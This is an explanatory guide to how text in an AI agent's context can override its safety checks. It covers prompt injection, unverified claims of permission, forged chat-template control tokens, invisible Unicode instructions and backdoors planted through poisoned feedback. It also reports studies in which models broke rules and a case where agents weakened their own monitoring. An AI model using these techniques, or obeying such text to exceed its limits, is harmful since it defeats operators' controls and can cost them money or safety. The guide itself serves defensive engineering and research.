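# How text in a conversation can switch off an AI agent's safety checks, and how to prevent it

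## Why text cannot carry authority in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, sending messages or moving money. Because its mistakes have effects outside the chat window, developers add guardrails, which are any checks meant to stop the agent from taking a forbidden or unapproved action. Developers also build in ways to turn these checks off, because they sometimes interfere with testing the agent, showing it to a buyer or helping a customer whose case fits no rule. An in-band override is one that works through text in the agent's context or tool traffic.

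The context is all the text the model reads before its next output: instructions, messages, documents and tool results. Strangers write much of this text, including customers' e-mails and web pages. It appears alongside the developers' instructions, and a model may follow it as if it were an instruction too. Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022. An in-band override makes it more dangerous, because a stranger's text can then switch off the agent's safety checks.

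### One turn of an agent

In an invented example, a company's support agent reads customer tickets, looks up orders and pays refunds. It may refund up to $200 on its own, and a larger refund needs a manager's approval. The payment tool accepts any amount because it also handles the refunds that managers approve, so the $200 limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's written instructions. Before a sales demonstration, the developers got tired of waiting for a manager to click "approve", so they added a sentence saying that the limit does not apply if a certain phrase appears in the conversation. Nobody removed that sentence after the demonstration.

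The arrangement is ordinary apart from the phrase. A developer describes plans for almost the same agent in *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a post on a Shopify community forum. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that OpenAI advises developers to let agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a human.

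When a ticket arrives, the refund agent goes through a loop:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles the context. It joins the developers' instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, any stored notes and the customer's ticket into one sequence of text.
2. The model reads the sequence and produces either a reply or a tool call, a structured request that the harness carry out an action with given arguments. Here it asks for the customer's order record.
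3. The harness executes the call.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again. Now the model may request a refund of $85, and the loop runs once more.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in the company's software-development agent. The cycle repeats until the model stops making tool calls and writes a message to the user. A single turn may contain hundreds of calls.

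In the agent loop, the model emits text and the harness acts on it, so the model never moves money itself. Whatever a tool returns is added to the same sequence that holds the instructions. If the order record has a "delivery notes" field that customers fill in, the model reads those notes before it decides on the refund. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, uses the term "context assembly" for the step that decides what enters the context, in what order and under what trust boundary. He argues that the protocols now used to connect agents to outside data do not settle those questions.

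A guardrail can sit in several places around the loop. Training and written instructions can make the model decline. A second model, called a guard model, can judge whether to allow the incoming ticket or the proposed tool call. Code in the harness can check a tool call's arguments against a limit before executing it. A person can also decide, and OpenAI's developer documentation recommends pausing the run for human approval before side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands.

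Someone looking for overrides should ask what each check reads. The model reads the entire context, so a ticket can influence it directly. A guard model also reads text, often the same text. Harness code can compare two numbers and ignore everything else, but nothing guarantees that it does. If the refund agent's developers had put the limit in code but had the code search the conversation for the demonstration phrase first, the check would be deterministic and easy to review, yet a customer could still switch it off by typing that phrase. The human approver reads whatever the approval screen displays, which is sometimes text the agent wrote.

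### In-band and out-of-band control

The terms "in-band" and "out-of-band" come from telephony, where engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. Telephone exchanges must send each other control signals, for example to report that a line is free or a caller has hung up, or to request a connection to a number. Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, explain that, with minor exceptions, the signals for each call had always travelled on the same channel as the conversation. In the American long-distance network, a tone switching on or off marked the start and end of a connection, and pairs of tones from a set of six represented the digits. This control was in-band because commands and content shared one channel, where the equipment told them apart by their sound.

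If a phone network takes its commands as sounds on the caller's line, a caller can issue commands by making the same sounds. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes the best-known case. In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, and a plastic whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone. AT&T sometimes changed the tones, made them more complicated or tried to keep them secret. Each measure stopped one trick but left the network open to the next, because the switches still took commands from the caller's line.

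Out-of-band control ended the whole class of fraud. In May 1976 the Bell System linked a switching office in Madison, Wisconsin, with one in Chicago by a new signalling system. In the same journal issue as Ritchie and Menard, Dahlbom and Ryan describe the system's data links as "completely independent of the communication paths used by customers". A whistle on a voice line no longer reached any equipment that could act on it. The change took years, and anyone who could produce the tones could still exploit a line that used them for signalling.

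The engineers had good reason to put signalling on the voice channel. Ritchie and Menard call it the "most practicable and economical approach" until newer technology arrived, and they mention fraud only briefly, in a list of complaints that also includes slow connections, too few available signals and the cost of equipment at both ends of every circuit. Years of study had found no workable replacement while the exchanges were electromechanical. Developers choose in-band overrides in agents for much the same reason, since a phrase in the chat takes no effort to add. But they have less excuse, because the harness is ordinary software and a company that runs one generally already has user accounts, a login system and a database. Those are most of the parts needed for an out-of-band control, which is carried by a separate, authenticated channel that neither the agent nor the text it reads can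 write to.

### Why a database can separate commands from data

The obvious fix would be to repair the shared channel so that the model reliably distinguishes instructions from a customer's text. A similar repair worked for databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and carelessly written programs used to paste a user's input directly into the text of the command. An attacker could write input that ended the intended command and began another, which is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank for the user's input, and the database fills in the blank only after working out what the command does, so even malicious input cannot become a command.

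In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the SQL injection precedent misleads people. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by enforcing a distinction that the database engine already makes between commands and values. A language model has no such built-in distinction to enforce. It receives one sequence of tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text, and predicts the next. In the post's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model has no mechanism that marks this sentence as text to score rather than obey. Even control tokens, the reserved tokens that mark where a system message begins, are part of the same sequence.

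Developers can still reduce the risk by training a model to rank instructions above anything in the data, labeling the data as data, or running a detector for known attacks. David C describes all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not contain it, and warns against blocking known phrases because an attacker can keep rewording a request. Bousetouane offers some evidence that the wording of a context matters. When the model stayed fixed and only the context varied, from poor to hardened, better guardrail coverage in the text went with better resistance to manipulation. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, and the scores come from its ProofAgent-Harness tool, so the size of the effect needs independent confirmation. Bousetouane also cautions that separation at the level of text "is not a complete security boundary" and does not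 replace access control.

Schneier thinks a researcher will someday find a way to separate commands from content, but points out that models are useful precisely because what they read changes what they do. David C is less hopeful, first calling it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, then arguing more firmly that the risk is inherent in language models, so no product can remove it and developers can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage. This difference hardly matters to someone building an agent now. Berkman Klein Center's *Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) summarises a proposal by Schneier and coauthors that assumes the attacker's first step will succeed and focuses on stopping the later ones, partly by restricting what an agent may do. Agents can still use the telephone remedy in this way, with permission to pay coming through a separate channel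 even though the model continues to read commands and content in the same one.

### The confused deputy

Some programs act for several people at once and mistakenly use one person's authority to carry out another's request. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story he calls "nearly true" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

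The user had no right to touch that file but did not need one, because the compiler carried authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it. In Hardy's words, it "had no way to keep them apart". Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds them inadequate. A check for forbidden file names misses any sensitive file that is not on the list. More elaborate rules for opening files broke legitimate programs or created new holes, and the last version Hardy wrote down needed fourteen logical operators. Hardy favours using a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. A user who wants output written somewhere has to hand over a capability for that place, which they can do only if they already hold one.

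The refund agent is a deputy of the same kind. It acts on a customer's request using the company's power to pay any amount. Suppose a customer keeps a $1,900 laptop but submits a ticket that asks for the money back and includes the demonstration phrase. The harness places the ticket in the context below the instructions. Under those instructions, the limit lapses when the phrase appears, so the model requests a refund of $1,900. The payment tool accepts any amount and pays it.

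The customer did not deceive the model. The model followed its developers' instructions exactly, and one with perfect resistance to prompt injection would also have paid the refund. Under the company's rules, a manager's approval allowed a refund above $200. The phrase now has the same effect, and nothing in the context shows who typed it or whether they had the authority to approve the refund. CERT.at (2025) recounts a story about an actor who slipped a marriage vow into a colleague's script, raising the question of whether the colleague was bound by the vow after speaking it. People can answer that question by considering who was on stage and why, but the refund agent has only the text.

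Hardy also observes that the compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The demonstration phrase was also harmless as long as the developers wrote the tickets and the payments were fake. A reviewer who looks at only the phrase or only the payment tool may find nothing to object to.

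David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", because the usual fixes for a confused deputy assume a program that can keep its two authorities separate when given the means. The post cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the refund agent's $200 limit is the most the company will pay on a stranger's word, and the agent should do nothing on its own that exceeds it while a stranger's ticket is in the context.

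### The reference monitor

Something other than the model therefore has to enforce the limit. Computer security has had a specification for this since *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The report assumes that the attacker is already a legitimate user, as a customer with a ticket is. It proposes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The report sets three requirements for this mechanism.

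- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked, with no path around it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson notes under the second requirement that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Anderson gives the example of GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. It suspended the hardware's memory check while working on a user's behalf, so all of its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions became security code, far too many to verify. The report also warns of a "trap door" that a malicious user could activate to suspend the controls.

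The demonstration phrase is a trap door that the developers installed themselves. The model decides whether the phrase has appeared and the $200 limit no longer applies, so the model is part of the security mechanism. So is every source of text that reaches it, including the ticket form, the order notes and any web page the agent opens. None of these is tamper-proof, and nobody can test a large language model on every text it might read. A few lines of code that compare the requested amount with $200 and look for a manager's recorded approval could pass all three tests, provided they run at every payment and read nothing from the conversation. Such a check is a gate, which is program code that allows or refuses each tool call at the point of execution.

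The reference monitor also depends on authentication that it does not supply. According to Anderson's report, the concept presupposes "positive identification (authentication) of all users at all times". A gate can check for a manager's approval only if the manager has logged in somewhere and left a record that neither the customer nor the agent could have written. The manager is then the principal, the authenticated person or service on whose authority an action is taken.

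## Phrases that persuade the model a rule no longer applies

A reviewer looking for ways a conversation can override an agent's rules should start with the rules written only in the agent's instructions. No code enforces these rules, so the model decides each time whether they still apply. The refund agent's demonstration phrase is easy to spot because its developers wrote the exception down. Most prompt-only rules have no secret phrase, but a customer can still try to persuade the model that they no longer apply.

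Suppose the developers delete the demonstration phrase and keep only the sentence that limits refunds to $200 unless a manager approves more. Several kinds of text could still get a larger refund out of the agent:

- **A claim of permission or rank.** The ticket states that its writer is a manager, or that a manager has already agreed.
- **A claim that the rules have changed.** The ticket announces that the company raised the limit this morning, or that the conversation is only an exercise.
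- **An ordinary instruction misread as permission.** A real supervisor asks the agent to clear the backlog of complaints by evening, and the model takes this to cover refunds above the limit.

### Why these work on a helpful model

Developers train models to do what people ask, and most people who mention their job or say they have permission are telling the truth. A model that doubted all of them would be tiresome to use. A bank clerk can check a claim by asking for a card or ringing the customer back, but the model has only the text. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that many attacks succeed because models often give a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. Models tuned on human feedback also tend to agree with whatever position a user states, which helps anyone who presents the decision as already made.

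A claim that the rules have changed can persuade a model because rules do sometimes change. Developers revise their instructions and users may change their requests, so a useful model has to accept updates. It makes a mistake when it accepts one from someone with no authority to issue it. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user claimed that the earlier instructions had expired, and a model without special training granted the access it was supposed to withhold.

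A model can misread an ordinary instruction even when nobody lies to it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers an October report in which OpenAI described two agents that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. People seldom list everything a request doesn't allow, so the model has to infer the limits from the task. A filter for hostile text won't flag such a request.

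### Blunt commands and quiet claims in a medical model

*Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (Buskila, 2026) compared claims of this sort with plain insistence. MedGemma-4B is a small medical model that anyone can download. Its documentation lists uses that Google prohibits, and Buskila chose five: stating a specific drug dose, giving a definite diagnosis, prescribing a treatment, declaring whether two drugs are safe together, and advising someone to skip emergency care. A program generated 50 questions for each use from templates.

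The model was asked six versions of every question, three times each, and gave 4,500 answers in total. The first version was the plain question, and the second repeated it three times. Two others opened with a blunt command, one to disregard prior knowledge and one to answer regardless. The fifth presented the question as an item from a medical licensing exam. The sixth said that the patient's doctor had already given a specific piece of unsafe advice, and asked whether the model agreed. A second language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a hedge or compliance. The table gives the percentage of answers that complied, and so broke the documented rule.

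| Version of the question | All topics | Diagnosis | Dose | Treatment | Skipping emergency care | Drug combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29.0 | 32.9 | 17.3 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 87.3 |
| Repeated three times | 37.3 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| Command to disregard knowledge | 32.7 | 52.0 | 18.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| Command to answer | 32.1 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 |
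| Doctor's supposed advice | 43.7 | 59.3 | 36.0 | 47.3 | 25.3 | 50.7 |
| Exam question | 53.1 | 84.0 | 71.3 | 18.0 | 0.7 | 91.3 |

The blunt commands added three or four points overall, a difference that was not statistically significant in the study's paired tests. Buskila calls them "essentially inert", which is a little strong, since they raised compliance on diagnosis by 15 and 19 points. The exam version was the most effective overall but had no effect on the emergency rule. Only the doctor's supposed advice got the model to break that rule. In one case, the model told a patient to stay at home after a seizure of more than five minutes because the doctor had said so. The patient in these questions claims no rank and relies on the authority of somebody outside the conversation, whom the model cannot question.

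Buskila points out that a filter for obvious override commands would catch the versions that barely worked but miss the two most effective ones, which read like ordinary requests. A reviewer who tests an agent only with obvious commands may therefore conclude that it follows its rules reliably.

The study covers one small model answering templated questions in English, with no tools to act through, so its percentages are weak evidence about larger models or agents. They also measure rule-breaking more than harm, since many of the answers on drug combinations were correct warnings. The percentages also depend on the choice of judge. Buskila ran two further automatic judges, and all three gave the same label to only 36.1% of answers. Buskila argues that the ranking of the versions holds despite this disagreement, and the exam version comes first or second under every judge. But the judge that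 matched text patterns scored the doctor version at 7.5%, below the plain question's 12.9%. Buskila cautions that this judge's figure for the doctor version is not comparable with the others, so the finding about authority rests on the two judges that are language models.

### Claims of authorisation in attackers' logs

Some evidence from real use comes from conversation logs that attackers left behind. In August 2026 the security research group Cisco Talos published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of such logs, which AI applications such as coding assistants store on the machines that run them. It found that most of the time the person simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated disguises. Claims to own the target were among the most common, and calling the work a security competition or a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders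 for reporting flaws, often helped.

In one log, a model objected to a mass mailing because the subject lines implied that recipients held accounts with the sender. The operator answered that the addresses came from a site they used to run. Based on that unverified claim alone, the model decided that the subject lines were accurate. It also supplied its own explanation for dataset names that pointed to other companies.

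Another operator wrote the claim of approval into the assistant's persistent memory, so it entered every new context without the operator having to repeat it. This makes stored memory as important for reviewers to read as the system prompt, especially if the agent can write to memory while handling text from strangers.

Models sometimes pushed back. One asked for a link to a bug bounty programme or a written scope before it would test a company's systems, and another refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. Asking for a document makes bluffing harder, but a pasted document is still text from the person who wants permission. In the logs, an apparently legitimate researcher gave the model a file listing which systems it could test, but a dishonest user could write a file in the same format.

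These logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and Talos gives neither the total number of requests nor a refusal rate. People whom a model refused at once probably left little to find. The logs show that unsupported claims worked repeatedly and on more than one product, but not how often such claims succeed or whether one model resists them better than another. Talos's Biasini advises companies, "Don't trust model guardrails," in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

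The people in the Talos logs were mostly talking to their own assistants, whereas a refund agent has to read claims from strangers. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such a claim in a 2025 e-mail that outside researchers had used against ChatGPT. The e-mail looked like a routine follow-up about a restructuring and mentioned in passing that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. When OpenAI tested the attack with a user request for thorough research into the day's e-mails, it worked half the time. According to OpenAI, classifiers that screen incoming text usually miss such messages, because detecting them means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

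### Training a model to rank its instructions

The main remedy within the model is the instruction hierarchy, which trains it to give messages priority according to their source. In the 2024 version from Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, the system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then the results of tool calls. OpenAI has since added a developer message between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the instructions at rank i allow, counting down from the highest rank. Then:

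Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model obeys a lower-ranking message only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with a maths tutor whose developer has told it to help without giving away answers. If a student asks for just the answer, the tutor can't satisfy both the student and the developer, so it follows the developer's instruction and offers a hint. If the student asks for the hint in Spanish, the tutor should give it in Spanish, because doing so doesn't break the developer's instruction.

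Wallace and colleagues built training examples for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it could not proceed. They treated every instruction in a web page or other tool result as conflicting, which is stricter than their rule for users.

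They applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a copy that had similar training but none of these examples. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Describing the ranking in the system message without this training worked much less well, so a developer gains little by adding a sentence that tells the model to ignore attempts to override it. The trained model also refused more harmless requests on two tests, including some that resembled attacks. They concede that the models are "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks". Three months later, Willison (2024) reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had concluded, after a weekend of testing, that system instructions are "still not a security boundary".

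Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, made the training harder to game. Their tasks are simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a certain word, so a failure means that the model chose the wrong instruction to follow, not that the task was too difficult. A short program grades each response. An attacking model writes a conflicting message, tries it on the model being trained, and revises it based on the result. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model loses points if it refuses them.

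The retrained version of GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, followed the higher-ranking instruction 94.1% of the time on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Its score on an internal set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. Its results on science and mathematics questions barely changed, but its answers won 66% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 71%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

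Researchers are still changing how they train models to prioritize instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sorts instructions into five ranks and trains the model to separate right from wrong answers more sharply when the conflicting instructions are further apart in rank. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) runs two conflicting text-processing instructions as small programs to produce a correct and an incorrect answer for the model to learn from.

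### Whether better training could be enough

Given these gains, a developer might reasonably ask whether it could just wait for a model that follows its written rules. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human employee, though it adds that using one may not always be feasible or affordable. A company that trusts its staff to follow written rules might then trust such a model to do the same.

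The perfect score on prompt injections came from a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also tested the model against people who could adapt their attacks, paying 127 remote workers to try to break it. For each task, the workers who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. They broke 36.2% of tasks with the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% with the retrained version. Adding a monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each response, lowered the retrained version's rate to 7.1%. An attacking model trained against the retrained version also succeeded more often as its training continued.

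Only about 0.4% of attempts succeeded against the retrained model. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in roughly 175 tries. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and keeping a PIN secret is a different task from refusing a refund. But opening a support ticket is free, and a single success against the refund agent can pay $1,900.

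The ranking also depends on the harness labelling each message correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because training gives more influence to whatever carries a privileged label. Ordinary code easily mislabels text. Wallace and colleagues note that developers who want a summary typically paste the document into the same message as the request, which gives a stranger's text the same rank as the developer's instruction. They recommend putting the task in the system message and the document in a separate, lower-ranking message.

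Even with perfect labels, the refund rule would remain a problem because it depends on a manager's approval. A ticket that reports this approval doesn't contradict the rule, so ranking the messages can't settle whether the model may pay the $1,900. That depends on whether the manager actually approved it. Training can make the model less likely to accept such reports. For example, the retrained GPT-5-Mini was much better than the original at resisting fake system messages that gave the attacker authority. But if a real manager writes in the same chat as the customers, the model has to accept approval claims from both or reject them from both.

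Ranking messages by source doesn't stop a model from misreading an ordinary instruction as permission to skip a safety check. When a supervisor asks for the backlog to be cleared, the model is right to rank the message highly, because the supervisor is a legitimate source. Its mistake is to think the instruction permits more than it does. A better model may judge this more accurately, but sensible people will still disagree about what some requests permit.

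Training is still worth having because it makes failures rarer, but it puts no limit on what one failure can cost.

### Finding the rules that only a prompt enforces

A reviewer can find these rules without attacking the agent, by assuming that the model will break each one at some point.

1. Collect all the text that the company puts into the context, including system and developer messages, tool descriptions, project files and stored memory. Copy out every sentence that forbids something, sets a limit or requires approval.
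2. For each rule, look for code that would refuse the action if the model requested it anyway, and check that this code does not take its answer from the conversation. A guard model does not count, since it can misread consent too.
3. For each rule without such code, write down any exceptions and everyone who could write text that claims to meet them.
4. Ask what happens if the model ignores the rule. Assume that it sends the most damaging arguments the tool accepts, as often as the harness allows.

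For the refund agent, part of the list might look like this:

| Rule in the prompt | What happens if the model ignores it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reply politely, in the customer's language | A customer gets a rude or unreadable reply | Leave it in the prompt |
| Refund no more than $200 without a manager's approval | The payment tool pays whatever amount the model requests | Enforce it in code |
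| Look up only the order named in the ticket | The model reads another customer's address and may repeat it | Restrict the lookup tool |
| Refund each order only once | A customer collects several refunds for one order | Check past payments in code |

The rule about refunding an order only once is easy to overlook, because each of the repeated payments can stay under $200.

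## Hidden tokens and secret strings that change what a model does

A claim of permission works through its meaning and can be phrased in many ways, but other overrides depend on particular characters. A string of this kind in a customer's ticket can change what an agent does without making any argument, and a person who checks the ticket may see only meaningless characters or nothing at all. Reading the agent's instructions won't reveal most of these strings, so finding them requires examining the software that prepares text for the model and, in some cases, how the model was trained.

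### How separate messages become one sequence

The harness labels each message with a role, such as system, user or tool, then joins the messages into one sequence using formatting rules called a chat template. For the refund agent, the template writes each message as an opening marker, the role, the text and a closing marker. The developers' instructions have the role "system", the ticket has "user" and the order record has "tool". A program called the tokenizer converts the sequence into token numbers and reserves some numbers for the markers, which become the control tokens.

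In principle, a model can work out where any text came from just by looking back to the latest control token and reading the role that follows, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*.

Control tokens no longer reliably mark where messages begin and end if the tokenizer also produces them from matching text inside a message. Suppose a customer fills the "delivery notes" field with the characters that close a tool result and open a system message. The tokenizer converts them into the same tokens that the template would have produced, so the model receives a forged instruction that is identical to a real one.

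Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually come with tokenizers that convert a marker typed into a message into the real control token. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 popular chat tokenizers and found that all of them did this. The usual advice is to switch on an option that encodes these strings as ordinary text. With the option on, a message could still forge at least one control token in 56.6% of the tokenizers, because the option covers only the tokens that the model's publisher has declared special. Publishers often leave out the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that the option missed tool markers in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. Agents therefore tend to lack protection against forged markers in tool results, which often contain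 text written by strangers.

### Encoding untrusted text as plain text

The repair is to stop using one encoder for both the template and the messages. Let C be the set of control tokens that the template can write, and E(t) the set of tokens that the encoder produces from a text t. A message cannot forge structure if:

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an outsider might write.

Yang and colleagues get this guarantee by deleting the table that links marker spellings to reserved numbers from the encoder that handles messages. The template inserts its control tokens directly as numbers, so it no longer needs the table. If a ticket contains a marker's spelling, the model receives it as ordinary fragments of text. The researchers tried 16,415 altered spellings of markers, with changes such as extra spaces or different character widths. Without any defence, 27.3% produced a control token. The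 usual option lowered this to 5.1%, and the separate encoder lowered it to zero.

Filters that delete or replace the marker strings also blocked every altered spelling, but they damage text that legitimately contains markers, such as an error log that a customer pastes into a ticket. On 200 questions about such text, models answered 2.2% correctly after deletion and 59.9% with the separate encoder. The questions were synthetic, so they don't measure how often an agent will encounter such text.

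Zhan and colleagues measured how much protection the separate encoder adds by giving models the same forged markers in both encodings. Encoding the markers as ordinary text cut the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the rate fell by only 8 points, because the model could still recognise the forged turn from its wording while reasoning. Yang and colleagues found a smaller effect on the most obvious attack. The table shows how often an injected instruction succeeded in their tests, averaged over models.

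| What introduces the injected instruction | Standard encoding (%) | Separate encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Forged user message | 99.9 | 92.8 |
| Forged system message | 46.9 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | 33.1 | 7.4 |

Text that only resembled a message boundary worked nearly as well as a real one, and the forged system message worked better when its markers were plain text. But the system message in these tests contained only the task, with no warning about injected instructions. With one added sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data, the undisguised instruction succeeded 4.1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and never on Ministral-3-8B. The forged user message still succeeded 98.3% and 99.0% of the time, respectively. With the separate encoder, those rates fell to 50.0% and 23.3%. Control tokens probably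 matter most when the model would otherwise have resisted, as a careful developer intends.

Commercial models are also vulnerable to imitation markers. Edelman and colleagues tested models on malicious tasks requested either by the user or in fake user messages placed in tool results. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the tasks when the request came from the user and 47.8% when it came from a fake message. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 34.8% and 22.0%, respectively. The attacker in these tests could insert any characters, whereas some real tools escape or remove some characters. Edelman and colleagues suggest that models learn to infer a message's source from its style and layout because this nearly always gives the right answer in training. In a small-scale experiment, training a model to resist fakes based on style made it more vulnerable to fakes based on layout.

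To check a tokenizer, a reviewer should list every marker the template can write, including those for tools and reasoning, and put each one in a test message and a test tool result. The test must go through the same serving software as real traffic. The reviewer must inspect the token numbers, because a control token and ordinary tokens that spell out the same marker look identical in a log. A number reserved for a control token is a fault if it appears inside a message. If the encoder cannot produce those numbers from message text, an attacker cannot forge control tokens on that path but can still imitate them. Anyone running their own model can add a detector like the one Edelman and colleagues built, which reads the model's internal activity and flags tool results that the model is treating as a user's words. With a hosted model, the provider controls the tokenizer, so an outside reviewer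 can test only behaviour.

### Characters that people cannot see

Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems, includes many invisible characters that control layout. One group, the Tags block, duplicates ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation in a form that almost no font displays. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that security researchers have known since 2024 that several leading models read these characters as text and follow instructions written in them. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) describes another group, 256 variation selectors, which change how the preceding character looks but have no visible effect on ordinary letters. A manager could approve a ticket that appears to contain one sentence while the model also receives a hidden second paragraph.

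*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models act on such text. Each test was a trivia question with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced 8,308 answers, some with a tool for running code and some without. The tool made the largest difference, because it let a model write a short program to decode the characters. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the hidden instruction in 0.8% of cases without the tool and 49.2% with it. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 0.1% and 20.6%.

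Most of those tests included a hint in the system prompt about the hidden characters. When there was no hint, models followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time without the tool and between 0% and 11% of the time with it. These lower rates are the better guide for the refund agent, because a stranger who can only write a ticket can't put a hint in the system prompt. They are still too high for a payment limit, and an agent that loads tool descriptions from outside may pick up the hint from those descriptions.

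Unicode normalisation does not remove tag characters, variation selectors or zero-width spaces, though developers often expect it to. It converts different encodings of the same text into one standard form. Its stronger "compatibility" version also turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, but it still leaves the hidden characters in place. The compatibility version also damages some visible text, such as by turning 10² into 102, which matters in a ticket about measurements.

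Removing invisible characters takes a separate filter, and one that removes all of them will damage legitimate text. Graves warns that zero-width joiners are necessary in Indic scripts and in emoji built from several parts. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, and the flag emoji for Scotland and Wales contain tag characters. A support agent can reasonably drop the whole Tags block and lose a few flags, but it should keep joiners where the surrounding script uses them and remove long runs of invisible characters that no script needs. Any filter for control markers has to run after normalisation, because normalisation can turn a full-width imitation of a marker into the exact spelling.

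A reviewer can have the harness print the code number of every character in a sample of stored messages, and make approval screens show invisible characters as visible symbols. No fixed list of invisible characters will be complete. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and kept 130 as invisible, but cautions that visibility depends on the program displaying them. A filter for such characters also can't catch ordinary letters that a web page hides by showing them in white on a white background.

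### Triggers planted in the weights

A developer can read a tokenizer's configuration, but a trigger is harder to find because it exists only in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Somebody who can alter the training data can create what researchers call a backdoor by adding examples in which a particular string, the trigger, precedes the behaviour they want. The trained model behaves normally until the string appears.

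In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tampered with the human ratings that developers use to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This planted a backdoor, a trigger word that made the model comply with any prompt containing it. They also found this kind of backdoor significantly harder to plant than earlier ones.

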